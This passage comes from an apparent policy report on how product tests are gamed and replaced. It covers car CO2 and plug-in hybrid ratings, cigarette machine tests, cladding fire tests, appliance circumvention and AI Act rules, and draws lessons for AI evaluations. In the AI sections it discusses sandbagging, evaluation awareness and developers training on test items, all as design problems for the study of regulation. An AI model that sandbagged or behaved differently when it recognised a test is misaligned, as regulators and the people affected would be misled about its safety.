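In July 2018 the Commission reported that some carmakers were inflating their cars' CO2 figures under the WLTP. Declared figures were on average 4.5% higher than the laboratories' measurements, and in some cases 13% higher. Some carmakers had switched off the stop-start system for the test or started the test with an empty battery, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge the battery.

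Carmakers had good reason to declare high values because the EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 WLTP average. A higher starting point would make every later target easier to meet. Suppose a maker's true average is 115 g/km and it declares 4.5% more, or about 120. A 15% cut then requires it to reach 102 g/km instead of 98. Makers pay €95 for each gram over the target on every car they register, so the difference, 4.4 grams before rounding, could be worth €418 million a year to a company selling a million cars.

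This was the carmakers' version of sandbagging, and a check for products that do better in the test than in use would not have caught it. EU lawmakers responded by basing the baseline on measured values instead of declared ones. They could do so easily because the Commission caught the problem before 2021, while the baseline could still be changed.

### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or on petrol, so its official CO2 figure depends on how often the owner charges it. The WLTP measures the car in both modes and combines them:

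official CO2 = *u* × *B* + (1 − *u*) × *P*

where *B* is emissions in battery mode, *P* is emissions with the battery empty, and *u* is the utility factor, the assumed share of driving done in battery mode. The laboratory can measure *B* and *P*, but *u* is a prediction about people.

The EU chose an optimistic prediction of the share of driving that plug-in hybrids would do on battery power, and planned to lower it in two steps from 80% to 34% by 2027, according to Sanchez in *Study finds PHEVs pump out 5 times more carbon than claimed*. If a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km on petrol, this change raises its official figure from 32 g/km to 106 g/km, even though the car itself is the same.

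Actual drivers are closer to the second assumption. A study of about a million plug-in hybrids, summarised in Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, found an average fuel use of 5.9 litres per 100 km, against roughly 7 for combustion cars. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by a campaign group that wants stricter rules, compares two years of EU data:

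| Year of registration | Official | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 g/km | 138 g/km |
| 2024 | 24 g/km | 145 g/km |

The official emissions figure fell by about 15% while real emissions rose by 5%. This fits the definition of gaming regardless of intent, though the label is arguable because carmakers don't decide how often people plug in. Longer-range batteries probably explain part of the fall, since the formula lowers the official figure for cars with more electric range, whether or not their owners use it.

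The first correction took effect in 2025, and the second was due on 29 November 2026 for newly approved models. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026) reported that ACEA, the carmakers' association, had lobbied to cancel the second correction. On 28 November, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the postponement would apply retroactively and that member states or Parliament may still object. The committee of national representatives is to vote on 8 December, according to *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026).

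The Commission argues that the freeze gives manufacturers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and favours those with a longer range. A longer range does let a conscientious owner drive more on electricity, but official figures already reward range, and the gap has widened every year since measurement began. The delay also has no technical justification, since the data are in and the new factors were ready to apply. The Commission says it will update the factors regularly from real driving data starting in 2030 (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*).

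### Fuel meters, retesting and Euro 7

Since 2021, new combustion cars and plug-in hybrids in the EU have had to carry a meter that records lifetime fuel use and distance. The newest dataset came out in September in the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026). After cleaning, it covers 9.9 million vehicles, about 9 million of them cars, far more than any earlier check on a codified test in Europe.

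The meters show that the WLTP is much better than the NEDC, but official emissions still fall faster than real ones. Díaz and colleagues found that the official average for all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, and estimated that real emissions fell by 15%. Without zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the estimated real one by 1%, so nearly all the real reduction came from people buying electric cars.

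The gap also differs between makes, averaging 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat when plug-in hybrids are excluded. Some of this difference may reflect who buys the cars and how they drive, so a wide gap alone is weak evidence against a company, though it is a sensible way to choose whose cars to retest.

American regulators had long done this kind of retesting, and Uwe Tietge of the ICCT credited it with keeping the gap smaller in the US, in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). EU authorities now also check cars already in service against their official CO2 values. In an August 2026 decision, the European Commission (2026) applied a deviation found in such a check to every car in the same family that the manufacturer had registered in 2024. This raised the company's fleet average without any change to the WLTP. Correcting the score is much quicker than correcting the test, and it removes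 most of the profit from gaming.

Euro 7, the next generation of emissions rules, applies to new car models from 29 November 2026, the day the utility factor was supposed to change. At present, a garage or inspector reads most fuel meters when the car comes in, and only if the owner consents. Díaz and colleagues therefore had data on 42% of the non-electric cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those from 2023. Euro 7 requires cars to send the readings wirelessly to the manufacturer, which passes them on to the authorities, so the data should arrive sooner and more often. It also requires cars to monitor their own pollutant emissions in use. Battery-electric cars are exempt from energy reporting in the first stage, so for now nobody will collect the same evidence about their official consumption.

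The Commission must also publish, by the end of 2026, a method for adjusting each maker's CO2 performance from 2030 if its gap grows. The ICCT recommends starting these adjustments in 2027 and lowering the maker's future targets to make up for the excess.

### Who gains when firms game a rule

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) uses an economic model of gaming, fitted to the European car market, to simulate the effects on car buyers. Buyers had to pay for more fuel than the brochure figures implied, but they still came out ahead under a wide range of assumptions, even when the false figures fooled them.

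An invented example shows why. Suppose it costs €1,000 per car to meet a CO2 target honestly and €100 to meet it by gaming. If competition passes 80% of the saving on to buyers, the price falls by €720. The false figures also lead one buyer in ten to pick the wrong car and lose €300, an average loss of €30 per buyer. Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, a summary of the research, also puts the harm from mistaken choices below the price effect, at about a tenth of it in many of the simulations. The example leaves out the fuel that a better engine would save. Those savings are presumably why the result depends on a rule strict enough to make companies cut emissions further than their customers would pay for.

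The losers are the people the rule was meant to protect, which for CO2 means nearly everyone. The summary also reports that such a rule roughly triples a single firm's gain from gaming the test when its competitors stay honest, so although the rule makes the test worth having, it also makes it hard for companies to stay honest.

### What carries over to AI tests

The buyers of a high-risk AI system are often not the people at risk from it. An employer who buys software to screen job applicants pays less if the developer gamed the robustness test, while the rejected applicants, who aren't customers, bear the harm. If Reynaert and Sallee are right about cars, a regulator shouldn't treat satisfied customers as evidence that an AI test works, or wait for customers to complain.

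AI tests may also come to include utility factors. Suppose a standard lets a developer count on human reviewers to correct the system's mistakes. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the standard assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the errors, the official error rate is 2%. If tired reviewers catch only 34%, the rate is 6.6%. Someone should measure the share of errors that reviewers catch in real workplaces, and the standard should fix the date and method of the update before any company's sales depend on the old number. The Commission's proposal of 28 November shows how vulnerable an update is when officials can still postpone it the day before it is due.

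Baselines can be gamed too. If a future AI rule required 30% fewer harmful answers than in the test's first year, developers would have a reason to do badly that year. A regulator could avoid this by taking the baseline measurements itself.

However, the fuel meter has no close equivalent in AI. CO2 per kilometre is the same quantity in the laboratory and on the road, and anyone can calculate it from fuel and distance. Measuring how often a medical AI system gives dangerous advice requires somebody to read or grade a sample of real cases, which raises questions of privacy and judgement that a fuel meter doesn't. A regulator could automatically collect simpler signals, such as how often doctors override the system, but these are proxies that a developer could learn to influence.

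Moving the test onto the road also worked unusually well for cars. Volkswagen's software recognized the test by physical signs of a laboratory, such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and those signs disappear on a road. A language model with evaluation awareness may recognize a test by the wording of its questions, and changing the location doesn't remove that cue.

Delayed evidence is also less useful for AI models than for cars. The ICCT's June 2026 report used meter readings from cars registered no later than 2023, but it was still useful because most of those cars will be on the road for another decade. At the recent pace of releases, an AI model would be about six generations old after three years, and few customers would still be using it.

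## What happens to products already approved

An authority that accepts that a test is broken has to decide how long makers may go on using it, and what to do about products that have already passed. When the WLTP replaced the NEDC, for example, cars with an NEDC approval stayed on the road. There are four main choices for the test itself:

| Choice | Legal effect of the old test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
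| Immediate withdrawal | Ends at once | No agreed check until a replacement is ready |
| Dated phase-out | Ends on a fixed date | Unsafe products go on passing until then |
| Warning | Continues, if makers run the test in a stated way | Makers and laboratories may read the warning differently |
| Parallel use | Continues beside the new test | Makers pick whichever test is easier |

An authority can combine these four approaches. The Commission's 2016 warning on phone radiation covered the period before a new version of the standard arrived, and most phase-outs include some parallel use. But none of the four removes a product from the people who already have it. That requires a separate order, such as a recall, and usually evidence about that particular product.

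### The date on which the presumption ends

In EU law, an old standard stops giving the presumption of conformity on the date the Commission sets for withdrawing its citation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/668* (2020), on protective equipment such as work gloves, climbing harnesses and chainsaw clothing, is a typical phase-out. Article 1 cites 19 standards with effect from 19 May 2020. Article 2 withdraws the citations of 14 older versions, on dates listed in an annex. For 13 of them the date is 19 November 2021, so makers could use either version for eighteen months. The other, for electrically insulating footwear, had needed only technical corrections, and its old citation was withdrawn after six months.

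The date applies to individual items, because the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, treats each one as placed on the market separately, even when thousands are identical. So if a maker delivered a pair of gloves made to the old version to a wholesaler on 18 November 2021, a shop could still sell them the following year. An identical pair delivered on 20 November had no presumption of conformity, and its maker was in the same position as the lawnmower company.

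The Commission said the delay was to give manufacturers more time to prepare. It didn't discuss how much protection the old versions gave, and it set the same date for rainwear as for gas-tight chemical suits. This approach is reasonable when a committee has improved a test that basically worked. But if unsafe products are passing the test, the length of the phase-out should depend on the harm they could do in the meantime.

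### Cigarettes: a withdrawal without a successor

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, told cigarette makers that they could generally state tar and nicotine figures if the figures came from a standard machine test. According to the FTC's 2008 notice in the Federal Register, the machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. The FTC knew that people didn't smoke like this, but no test of the time could copy a human smoker. Most health officials believed that less tar meant less cancer, so a uniform test that let smokers compare brands seemed useful.

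Makers then put tiny ventilation holes in the paper around the filter. On the testing machine, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke, which lowers the reading. Smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or lips and take bigger or more frequent puffs to get their usual dose of nicotine. In *Cigarette Design Features in Low-, Middle-, and High-Income Countries*, 82.1% of the filtered cigarettes from high-income countries had such holes. The holes were lawful, but they lowered the reading much more than they lowered what people inhaled.

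Nakazawa, Shigeta and Ozasa (2004), in *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, estimated the difference for 458 male smokers in Kyoto. They measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in the men's urine. The strongest brands had 11 times the nicotine yield of the weakest on the packet, but the men who smoked them had less than twice as much cotinine. Among the most dependent smokers, those on the weakest brands had only 15% less than those on the strongest. Among the least dependent they had 68% less, so the figures on the packet meant something for light smokers and very little for heavy ones. (The men had chosen their own brands, so other differences between them may have affected the comparison.)

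The FTC asked government scientists to look at the test in 1994 and proposed changes in 1997. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the test as it was, and health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review. In July 2008, the FTC proposed to withdraw the guidance. The four largest US manufacturers objected that the guidance should stay until someone approved a replacement. One warned that without a single test, companies would each choose their own method and confuse smokers further. The manufacturers also suggested disclaimers, such as "results may vary".

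The FTC withdrew the guidance on 26 November 2008, although scientists hadn't agreed on a better test and had no date for doing so. It wasn't willing to lend its name to misleading figures in the meantime. Most of the companies had asked for at least a year to adapt, but the FTC gave them until 1 January 2009, or until 1 March for shop displays, print advertisements already with publishers and packaging already printed.

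Companies could still run the test and quote its results, but they had to be able to defend the figures as truthful. The effect is similar when the Commission withdraws a citation. The FTC could end its guidance without a replacement test because the test had no pass mark, and cigarettes had never needed a good result to go on sale. As with the vacuum cleaner label, ending the guidance removed false reassurance without removing a safety check.

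### Why the EU still uses the machine

The EU limits the smoke from a cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Its 2014 tobacco directive requires laboratories to measure these by ISO methods, which leave the ventilation holes in the filter open. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested the filter cigarettes on sale in the Netherlands by a World Health Organization method that blocks the holes and takes larger, more frequent puffs (*What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?*, 2023). Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher than the manufacturers' figures, and every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide.

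In 2018, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national regulator to take filter cigarettes off the market. The regulator refused, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-160/20. The court upheld the directive's use of the ISO methods (*Filter cigarettes*, 2022). It wouldn't consider the foundation's studies in judging the rule's validity because they were newer than the directive. The ruling suggests that it will be hard to have a gamed test struck down using evidence that appeared after the test was codified.

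But the court also held that the methods bound only the companies, which could get the text from standards bodies, and not the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) reports that a Rotterdam court then sided with the foundation and gave the regulator six weeks to start enforcing the limits properly. The case went to appeal and back to Luxembourg. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the judges ruled that the foundation couldn't insist on another method, because it did have access to the ISO texts.

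The test is still in force after nearly eight years. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the foundation's website, TabakNee, now points to a revision of the directive as a possible remedy. The Commission has published an evaluation of the tobacco rules but wouldn't confirm a December date for proposing changes, according to Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*.

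The limits are probably a large part of the difficulty. The directive lets the Commission update the measuring method and lower the limits by itself, but not raise them. If the Commission adopted the World Health Organization's method and left the limits alone, it would ban every filter cigarette that RIVM tested. Some campaigners would welcome that, but it is a much bigger decision than correcting a measurement. If Parliament and the Council raised the tar limit to 30 mg to match the new method, they would appear to be allowing stronger cigarettes. Meanwhile, more products come to depend on the old test every year that the old limits stay in place.

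### Cladding: a product that can't be recalled by post

Cladding stays on a building for decades after the rules change, whereas cigarettes made under the old rules are gone within weeks. In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. In its final report, published in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made the cladding panels and insulation.

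Arconic made the panels, which sandwiched polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet them flat or have them folded into boxes called cassettes. The cassettes, which were used on Grenfell Tower, did far worse in fire tests, and the inquiry found that Arconic concealed this from the market for years.

Celotex made most of the insulation. In 2014 it passed a large-scale test of a complete wall that contained fire-resistant boards in critical places. Neither the test report nor the company's marketing mentioned the boards, so customers thought an ordinary wall had passed.

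Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the wall, relied on a successful test from 2005. It later changed the product, and tests of the new version in 2007 and 2008 were disastrous. It kept selling the new version using the 2005 result, and withdrew that test report only in 2020. Drafters of AI rules should study this example most closely, because AI developers change their products far more often than insulation makers do.

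Much of this was deception, and a better test would not have stopped a company from hiding the results. But the British rules also had a weakness. Since the early 2000s, official guidance had accepted either a European fire class or an older British one, Class 0, for the outer surface of a tall building. The Class 0 tests mainly examined the surface of a small sample, so a panel with an aluminium face could do well even if its core was combustible. The guidance set no end date for this parallel use, and a maker with a poor European result could sell panels on the strength of the British one.

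The government announced the end of the British classes on 2 September 2024, two days before the inquiry reported. It removed the classes for how readily a material burns from the guidance on 2 March 2025. The classes for fire resistance, meaning how long something like a wall or door holds back a fire, will stay until 2 September 2029, presumably to give makers of doors and other parts time to get new tests. The government had seen a wall with polyethylene-cored panels burn violently in a large-scale test in 2001, and the inquiry criticised it for keeping the results confidential. The six-month phase-out was short compared with the 23 years between that test and the announcement.

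New guidance does not remove panels already installed on a tower. England needed a separate programme to inspect buildings and replace cladding, and the National Audit Office put the likely cost at £16.6 billion in 2024. AI software should be far cheaper to fix, because its developer can often update every copy, or switch them all off, within a day. The costs then fall on customers, such as a hospital that has reorganised a department around the software.

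### The AI Act's grace period for unchanged designs

Some high-risk AI systems will never have to meet the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a system already on the market before the high-risk rules begin only if the developer later makes "significant changes" to its design. The amendments of July 2026 clarified that this exemption covers the whole type and model, so once a developer has lawfully supplied one unit, it may keep supplying others without further obligations or certification.

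This is more generous than the rule for gloves, where each pair counts separately. A company that sells its CV-screening program to a single employer in November 2027 can sell the same program to a thousand more in 2035 without ever having to pass a robustness test, as long as the design doesn't change. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

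The amendments don't define a significant change. According to a recital in the original Act of 2024, the term means in substance the same as "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the developer did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An exempt system has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. The likely answers below are therefore guesses about how authorities will apply the rule.

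| Change to the CV-screening program | Significant? |
|---|---|
| Correcting a label on the screen | No |
| Retraining on another year of applications | Depends on how many decisions change |
| Replacing the language model inside it | Almost certainly |
| Selling it to rank loan applicants | Yes, because its purpose changes |

The case in the second row will cause the most trouble. If a developer retrains the program every month and each update changes a random 1% of its decisions, about 11% will have changed after a year (1 − 0.99¹²), although no single update looked significant. An authority that examines only the latest update could eventually exempt a program that has little in common with the one sold in 2027. Kingspan's customers came to rely on a test of a different product in roughly this way.

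Many developers won't be able to keep their designs unchanged. A small company that rents a language model from OpenAI or Google has to change models when the supplier retires the old one, and it would then probably lose the exemption. A company that runs its own copy of an openly available model can keep it for as long as it likes. So two programs that do the same job could fall under different rules because a supplier retired a model.

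The exemption also rewards the wrong behaviour. A developer who discovers a bias in an exempt program may have to choose between leaving it alone and making a repair large enough to bring the program under the whole Act. Developers will also have a good reason to rush products out in the autumn of 2027. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that were lawful at launch, and without it small firms might drop useful ones. Those reasons justify a few years' grace, as for public authorities, but they are a weak argument for a permanent exemption.

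### Systems that passed a test which later failed

Article 111(2) doesn't help a developer who enters the market after the rules begin, passes the cited test, and then learns that the test is broken. The developer's legal duty was always to make the system robust, and that duty continues when the presumption ends. Under Article 20 of the Act, a developer who has reason to think that a system falls short must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. General doubts about the test might not count, but a bad score for that system on new test items surely would.

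The meaning of a phase-out date is less clear for software that customers use online. A glove maker places a new pair on the market every few seconds, so the new test soon applies to its production. A developer might argue that it placed its service on the market once, in 2028, and that a citation withdrawn in 2030 is irrelevant. If authorities accepted this, a phase-out would affect only new systems, and existing systems that gamed the old test could keep running for years.

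The authority could set two dates for switching to the new test. New systems would have to use it almost immediately, because nobody depends on them yet, while systems already in use would have several months to take it. Running an AI test usually takes days or weeks and needs no new factory, so eighteen months would be hard to justify for the test alone. Repairing a system that fails may take longer. Until it is repaired, the authority could let customers use it only under stated conditions, such as having a person check every rejection.

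### Retesting without punishing bad luck

The Act already requires some systems to be reassessed, because an outside assessor's certificate lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products. But developers of recruitment and credit-scoring software assess their own products, so they have no certificate to expire. The authority would have to ask them for a retest, starting with the systems that could do the most harm and those that seem to perform worst in use.

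A retest should use the version that customers are using. Otherwise a developer can retrain the system the week before the test and submit what is in effect a new product. A pass would then count in favor of the new version but provide no evidence about the decisions the old one made.

Retesting can also fail an honest developer's system by chance. Suppose the standard allows 2% harmful answers. On 1,000 new requests, systems with a true rate of 1.5% would give about 15 harmful answers on average, but roughly 8% of them would give more than 20 and fail despite meeting the standard.

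A second batch of requests fixes most of this. If the authority acts only when a system fails both batches, the chance of wrongly failing a system with a true rate of 1.5% drops below 1%, while one with a true rate of 4% still fails more than 99% of the time. But systems slightly over the limit pass more often. With a true rate of 2.5%, about a third would pass, compared with 18% under a single batch. That may be too many for medical advice, where a larger batch would be better than a second one.

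### Translating the old pass mark

The new test also needs a pass mark, and copying the old number may be wrong if the new test is harder. The obvious fix is to run some products through both tests and work out a conversion factor. RIVM's results for tar show why this can fail when makers have gamed the old test:

| Brand | ISO method, holes open (mg) | WHO method, holes blocked (mg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
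| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 | 22 | 2.8 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 | 2.8 |
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 | 17 | 1.7 |

If a regulator multiplied the 10 mg limit by Marlboro Red's ratio, the new limit would be 28 mg. Karelia S crème would then fail, although its old reading was less than a third of Marlboro Red's. Gauloises Brunes, which was at the old limit, would pass easily. No single factor could preserve the old verdicts, and a regulator shouldn't try to preserve them, because they depended on the holes.

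The invented products A to D, from the simple model of Goodhart's law, raise the same problem for AI. Their true safety levels were 72, 65, 60 and 50, and all but B passed. Suppose a new test measures the true level exactly. If the authority keeps the mark at 70, only A passes. If it wants three products to pass, as before, it has to lower the mark to 60, so B passes and D fails. To keep every approved product on sale, it would have to lower the mark for all products to 50, the true level of D, which gamed the old test the most.

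A better method is to calibrate the new test on systems that nobody could have prepared for the old one, such as those built before the old test was published. If several of these systems scored about 98% on the old items and 94% on the new ones, then 94% is a fair equivalent of a 98% pass mark. The systems should score close to the pass mark, since a conversion that holds for very weak systems may not hold for good ones. If the old mark was too lenient, the authority should tighten it openly and explain why, because developers will otherwise suspect that the conversion was a pretext for tightening it.

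### What honest developers can fairly ask for

A developer that passed honestly can reasonably object to being retested. It followed the law, paid for the test and perhaps promised customers a stable product, and now it has to pay again because other companies cheated or the committee wrote a poor test. Customers may also assume that any company facing a retest did something wrong.

The FTC's treatment of the cigarette companies suggests a fair limit to that complaint. It didn't pursue them for materials that relied on the old guidance and that they couldn't practicably withdraw in time, but it gave them no right to keep relying on that guidance. For AI, this would mean that the authority wouldn't fine developers for having used a cited test in good faith, and would give them a reasonable time to take the new one. The authority could also pay for the first retest, since the official test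 failed, and charge developers only for later attempts. But a developer who passed honestly can't fairly ask to keep an unsafe system on the market, because the developer's good faith doesn't help the people whom the system misjudges.

Honest developers also gain from a quick retest, because it removes competitors who saved money by gaming the old test. A long phase-out helps those competitors most, though industry groups usually request one on behalf of all their members. The developer of product B, which failed the old test despite being safer than C and D, has the strongest case for a quick retest. It has little reason to attend a consultation about phase-out dates because it has nothing on the market to protect, yet every month of delay keeps B off the market while C and D continue to be sold.

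## Writing rules so that a test can be replaced quickly

In most of the cases so far, officials knew that a test was bad long before they could replace it, because the detail that companies exploited was written into a text that took years to amend. For phones, that detail was a single number, the measuring distance. A drafting committee can reduce this delay by deciding in advance which parts of a test should stay fixed and who may change the rest. Regulators and testing bodies have tried at least six ways of doing this.

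### Fixing the goal and leaving the method open

A rule can state the required result and let developers choose how to demonstrate it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, roughly takes this approach. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to run state-of-the-art evaluations and guard against sandbagging, but it doesn't prescribe a test. When an evaluation stops working, the developer is supposed to switch to a better one, which doesn't require amending the code. Following the code gives no presumption of conformity, so none has to be withdrawn when an evaluation fails.

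The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act use the same approach in binding law. They ban systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. According to a recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The recital gives examples, such as cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, but sets no test or failure rate. Developers must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards.

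The main objection is that somebody has to decide what "sufficiently" means. Two developers can choose different tests and both report success, leaving an official to judge whether either test was good enough. The Commission could only begin enforcing the obligations behind the code in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well its officials can do this.

### Replacing the questions every month

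China has codified the recipe for a test and left the questions out. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers chatbots and other generative AI services for the public. It supports the government's filing and registration of these services. The standard lists 31 types of risk, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breach of privacy, and a reference appendix describes how to test for them:

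| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by hand and 1,000 automatically | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Testers must update the banks at least once a month and can do so without revising the standard. The last row is a good idea too, because it stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

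However, the appendix doesn't specify how many questions must change each month, so replacing one might be enough. A developer assessing its own service can also write its own test bank. The main text suggests using a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then retesting it. Neither that clause nor the appendix's description of the test bank requires the questions used for optimisation to be separate from those used for testing. Training on such questions may well make a model safer, but the score afterwards is poor evidence that it did. A monthly update would help much more if someone other than the developer wrote the new questions.

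The 90% pass mark also doesn't take into account which risks a model fails on. For some risks, including harm to a person's physical or mental health, the standard requires only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000. A model that failed every question on nine such risks, and no others, would score about 91% and usually pass. The American researchers who published the English translation were unsure how far the stricter parts of the standard could be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

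### Testing at points that nobody knows in advance

Household appliances show why a few fixed test points are risky. Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) reports on ANTICSS, an EU-funded project that looked for appliances built to do well in official tests. The standard test for washing machines uses a full load and a half load, which for one machine meant 10 kg and 5 kg. The project also ran it at other weights:

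| Load (kg) | Energy per wash (kWh) | In the official test? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | No |
| 4 | 0.63 | No |
| 5 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.95 | No |
| 6.5 | 0.92 | No |
| 8 | 0.88 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | Yes |

Adding one kilogram to a half load raised energy use by 73%, and a 6 kg wash used more energy than a full load. The project couldn't tell whether the washing machine recognised the exact test loads or simply ran efficiently near them. A laboratory that chose its loads at random would have caught the problem either way.

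Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, is moving towards choosing test conditions at random. It will announce ranges of speeds and positions instead of exact values, and test anywhere within them. "We need to step away from those single point optimisations," an official told CarExpert (*Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real-world testing*). Euro NCAP has already started doing this for crash-avoidance systems. Its technical manager told Auto Express that his team first studied how sensitive its results were to small changes, and that it adds only scenarios that can happen in real life (*Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake*). Its current rules, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), include verification tests and "robustness layers".

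Random tests involve luck. If one car is tested at a harder speed than another, its maker can fairly object, and a laboratory can't crash a thousand cars to average out the luck. AI tests are much cheaper to repeat. Suppose a system gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and two laboratories each put 1,000 questions to it, drawn at random from the same large bank. Their results will be within 1.2 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. With 10,000 questions each, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points. So laboratories can get reproducible results without asking the same questions.

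Keeping the whole question bank secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts, protects it further but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. OpenAI discovered the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, and a secret test with as many faults could fail good products for years.

### Banning circumvention whatever the test result

ANTICSS's clearest case of cheating was a dishwasher. The maker told test laboratories, but not customers, to remove the third rack, split the cutlery basket and change other fittings. These changes let the machine hold 16 place settings instead of 12. As sold, it used 29% more energy and 34% more water per place setting.

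At the time, EU ecodesign rules banned only products that detect a test and automatically change their performance. This dishwasher didn't detect anything, because the laboratory staff made the changes by hand. The EU's 2024 ecodesign law has a broader ban, which covers products pre-set to behave differently when tested, special instructions for testers, and products that get worse shortly after the customer starts using them. Member states must at least be able to fine offenders and temporarily exclude them from public contracts. An authority can therefore act against a cheat without changing the test.

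Proving that a product cheats is harder because, as Oeko-Institut explains, a product built to do well in the official test will also do well when an inspector repeats it. The project therefore changed one suspicious condition at a time, such as the load, and looked for unexplained changes in the result. It tested 24 models, most of which it had reason to suspect, and classed one as circumvention and five as borderline. These results are weak evidence of how common cheating is among ordinary appliances.

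Inspectors couldn't use the modified tests to enforce the law, and the project hadn't shown that the tests gave repeatable results. The 2024 law lets authorities verify products with harmonised standards or with "other reliable, accurate and reproducible methods", so a modified test might now be good enough if somebody first showed that its results were repeatable.

Some tricks may still escape the ban. One oven's manual contained a yoghurt recipe that required the cook to take out the shelf supports. Because the manual showed that the oven could work without them, the laboratory removed them before measuring its volume, and got 71 litres instead of 62. The recipe was in the customer's manual, so it was hard to call it an instruction for testers only. (Some customers presumably do make yoghurt.)

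A ban on special testing instructions would apply to a developer who gave a model cautious background instructions for the test and looser ones for customers. But the ecodesign law covers products "designed" to alter their behaviour when tested, which wouldn't fit a model that had picked up this behaviour in training. An AI rule would work better if it limited the difference between results in the test and in use, for example by requiring that a system's failure rate in use not exceed its rate in the test by more than a stated margin. The margin is necessary because ordinary users may ask harder questions than those in the test.

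### Revising on a schedule

Euro NCAP now updates its test protocols every three years, so carmakers can plan for the next version and the organisation can change a test without first proving that anyone cheated. Smaller corrections don't have to wait for the next update; the July 2026 rules for frontal collisions are already at version 1.2.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, runs a small overlap test that drives one front corner of a car into a barrier at 40 mph. It started with the driver's side because cars on the road always have a driver but don't always have a passenger. After the test started, 13 carmakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016).

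The institute then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on that side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The driver-side ratings were accurate, because the carmakers had improved protection for drivers, but some had apparently done little for front passengers. Developers could easily do the same with an AI test, for example by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests only in English when nobody tests it in Polish.

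IIHS (2017) introduced a passenger-side test the following year. By then many cars had better passenger airbags, which an IIHS engineer said appeared "designed to do well in our test" (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). Carmakers had evidently taken the provisional results as a warning. The better airbags also protect passengers in real crashes, which suggests that a testing body can improve safety by announcing what it will measure next, provided the new test is close enough to real life.

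Three years is a long time in AI, though. Companies can also lobby against a fixed date, as carmakers did with the plug-in hybrid update. Lobbying isn't much of a problem for IIHS or Euro NCAP, because a car can be sold without their ratings and no government has to approve their changes.

### Letting one body withdraw a method at once

In 2013, the American standards agency NIST withdrew, in an emergency, a method it had approved for generating unpredictable numbers. Computers need such numbers to create secret keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The method, Dual_EC_DRBG, was one of four that NIST had approved. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. In September 2013, news reports based on leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done this.

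| Date | What NIST did |
|---|---|
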